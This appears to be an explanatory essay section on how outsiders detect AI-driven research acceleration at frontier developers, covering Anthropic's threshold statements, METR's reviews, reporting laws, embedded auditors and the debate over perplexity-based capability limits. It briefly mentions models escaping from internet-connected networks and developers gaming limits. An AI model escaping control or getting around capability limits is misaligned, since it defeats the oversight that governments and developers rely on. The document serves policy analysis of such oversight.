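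Reed thinks the growing attention to internal deployment is misplaced. If he is right that AI needs experience in the wider economy, a lead in AI research would turn into industrial or military power more slowly than Chan and colleagues fear, though hacking and sabotage would remain dangers. Having few developers to supervise helps only if someone outside those firms knows what the firms are doing.

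### How outsiders learn of an acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls a voluntary framework, sets a formal threshold for AI-driven progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways of meeting it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to that.

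The other way is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline rate, which is either the fastest sustained progress the company saw without much help from AI or the pace it would expect now without that help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not be enough.

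Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the autumn of 2026:

| Date | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|
| August | AI was speeding up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | It might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had missed such an acceleration in the past, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 did not by itself meet the threshold, though this was uncertain |
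| 10 November | The company had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the last statement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models, so it doesn't contradict the statement about Mythos 5.2 a day earlier. Including expectations in a warning system makes sense because by the time benchmark scores show an acceleration, the research that caused it is already over, and the new models may be helping to build their successors. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic didn't say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

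The August statement could also have been more informative. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same risk report was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read both versions and calculated from one of the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

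METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it said the company might plausibly have crossed its threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Cotra, using only public evidence, concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

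This was an improvement on METR's first review of the subject. METR had found that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

Outside reviews like these depend on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information during METR's October assessment, and METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from the same month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report that Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic didn't block or redact the review, and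 the reviewers expect different terms in future.

Anthropic announced in documents for a public share sale that it had met its threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors need to know about serious risks to a company, so a share sale can bring out information that a developer might otherwise keep private. A developer that isn't selling shares to the public doesn't have to produce such documents.

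California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send regular summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The act exempts these summaries from public-records requests, and it doesn't require developers to report how fast their research is speeding up. The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to models placed on the market, so a developer might avoid many of the law's requirements by never releasing a model.

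Legislators could also demand the evidence that METR wasn't allowed to publish. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Legislators could then judge whether the redacted evidence justifies METR's conclusions, and Anthropic's rivals wouldn't see it as long as Congress kept it confidential.

### Auditors, reporting and speed limits

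Chan and colleagues published a broader set of proposals in September 2026. The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, as well as prominent academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their first priority is to let governments see what is happening. They propose placing auditors inside frontier developers and requiring each company to report:

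- how much of its research AI does
- how fast its models are improving
- how it divides its research spending
- whether and how it uses AI in high-stakes research decisions

Together, these figures would help show whether AI was causing an acceleration or the company was simply spending more. Auditors who worked at the company year-round could also notice a change within days, which occasional reviewers can't do.

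The second group of proposals would give governments ways to control an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest safety requirements that a developer must meet before it continues, a speed limit on the growth of AI's abilities, and the option to shut down dangerous experiments. Developers might have to do AI research on networks not connected to the internet, which would make it harder for people to steal a model and for the model to escape. Countries would share incident reports and prepare ways to verify any agreement to slow down. The third group would prepare society for the effects, for example with emergency plans for cyberattacks and job losses, and with ways for citizens and courts to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI.

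Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Such a limit requires deciding which activities count. They prefer to leave out some safety research and product work rather than use the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does. This is partly because giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Companies would have an incentive to relabel research as safety work, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless activities than miss important ones.

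Such a limit would slow research by less than it cut computing power. A Google DeepMind researcher guessed that ten times the computing power would make progress five times as fast, which implies that halving it would slow progress by nearly 40%. Better software could then undo much of the effect by getting more research out of each chip. Regulators would have to keep tightening the limit to hold the pace steady during a software intelligence explosion.

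### The exchange over capability limits

Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing down AI development. The signatories, who included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not settled what those tools should measure.

In November, Pachocki proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 2 means that predicting the next fragment is, on average, as uncertain as guessing between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. On OpenAI's private code, loss has fallen from about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7) for GPT-3.5. Models began solving open problems in mathematics when it reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1).

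Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on a series of limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on perplexity has an advantage over one on computing power because it would apply however a developer reached it. As one METR employee pointed out, much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on chips alone would not cover.

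Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supported the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They see competition as protection against concentrated power, but want shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. They proposed that limits on AI's abilities relative to people's could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to developers that didn't.

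Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and published Anthropic's own loss figures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning later in training, which he thought might be more dangerous.

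OpenAI's models illustrate the first objection. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. Nearly all of that gain came after the first stage of training, so a limit on loss would not have prevented it. Toby Ord also worries that the measured trend is distorted, because OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of private code.

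Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much a perplexity limit would slow progress, using models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as among the best reasoning models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, though he is unsure whether the result applies to frontier developers. If it did, and AI had doubled a developer's pace, the limit would return the developer to roughly its old pace. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the developer would move researchers and chips to the later stages of training.

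Different measures could cover each other's weaknesses. Perplexity could track the first stage of training, ability tests could track the finished model, and auditors could look for attempts to get around either measure. Scores can show whether one company is speeding up, Mowshowitz's main initial concern, even if they aren't comparable between companies. But a shared limit would need a common scale, or outsiders who could judge whether two developers had reached the same point.

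A shared limit would also remove the leader's advantage, because rivals could catch up while it waited. The leader would therefore lose the most by stopping and have the strongest incentive to cheat, especially if it expected progress to accelerate just beyond the limit. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't commit to following its recommendations for the industry unilaterally. But it has agreed to embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals do, and Kaplan's reply includes them. Neither Pachocki's essay nor Altman and Brockman's mentions them, although Pachocki had endorsed embedded auditors two months earlier as a co-author of Chan's paper.
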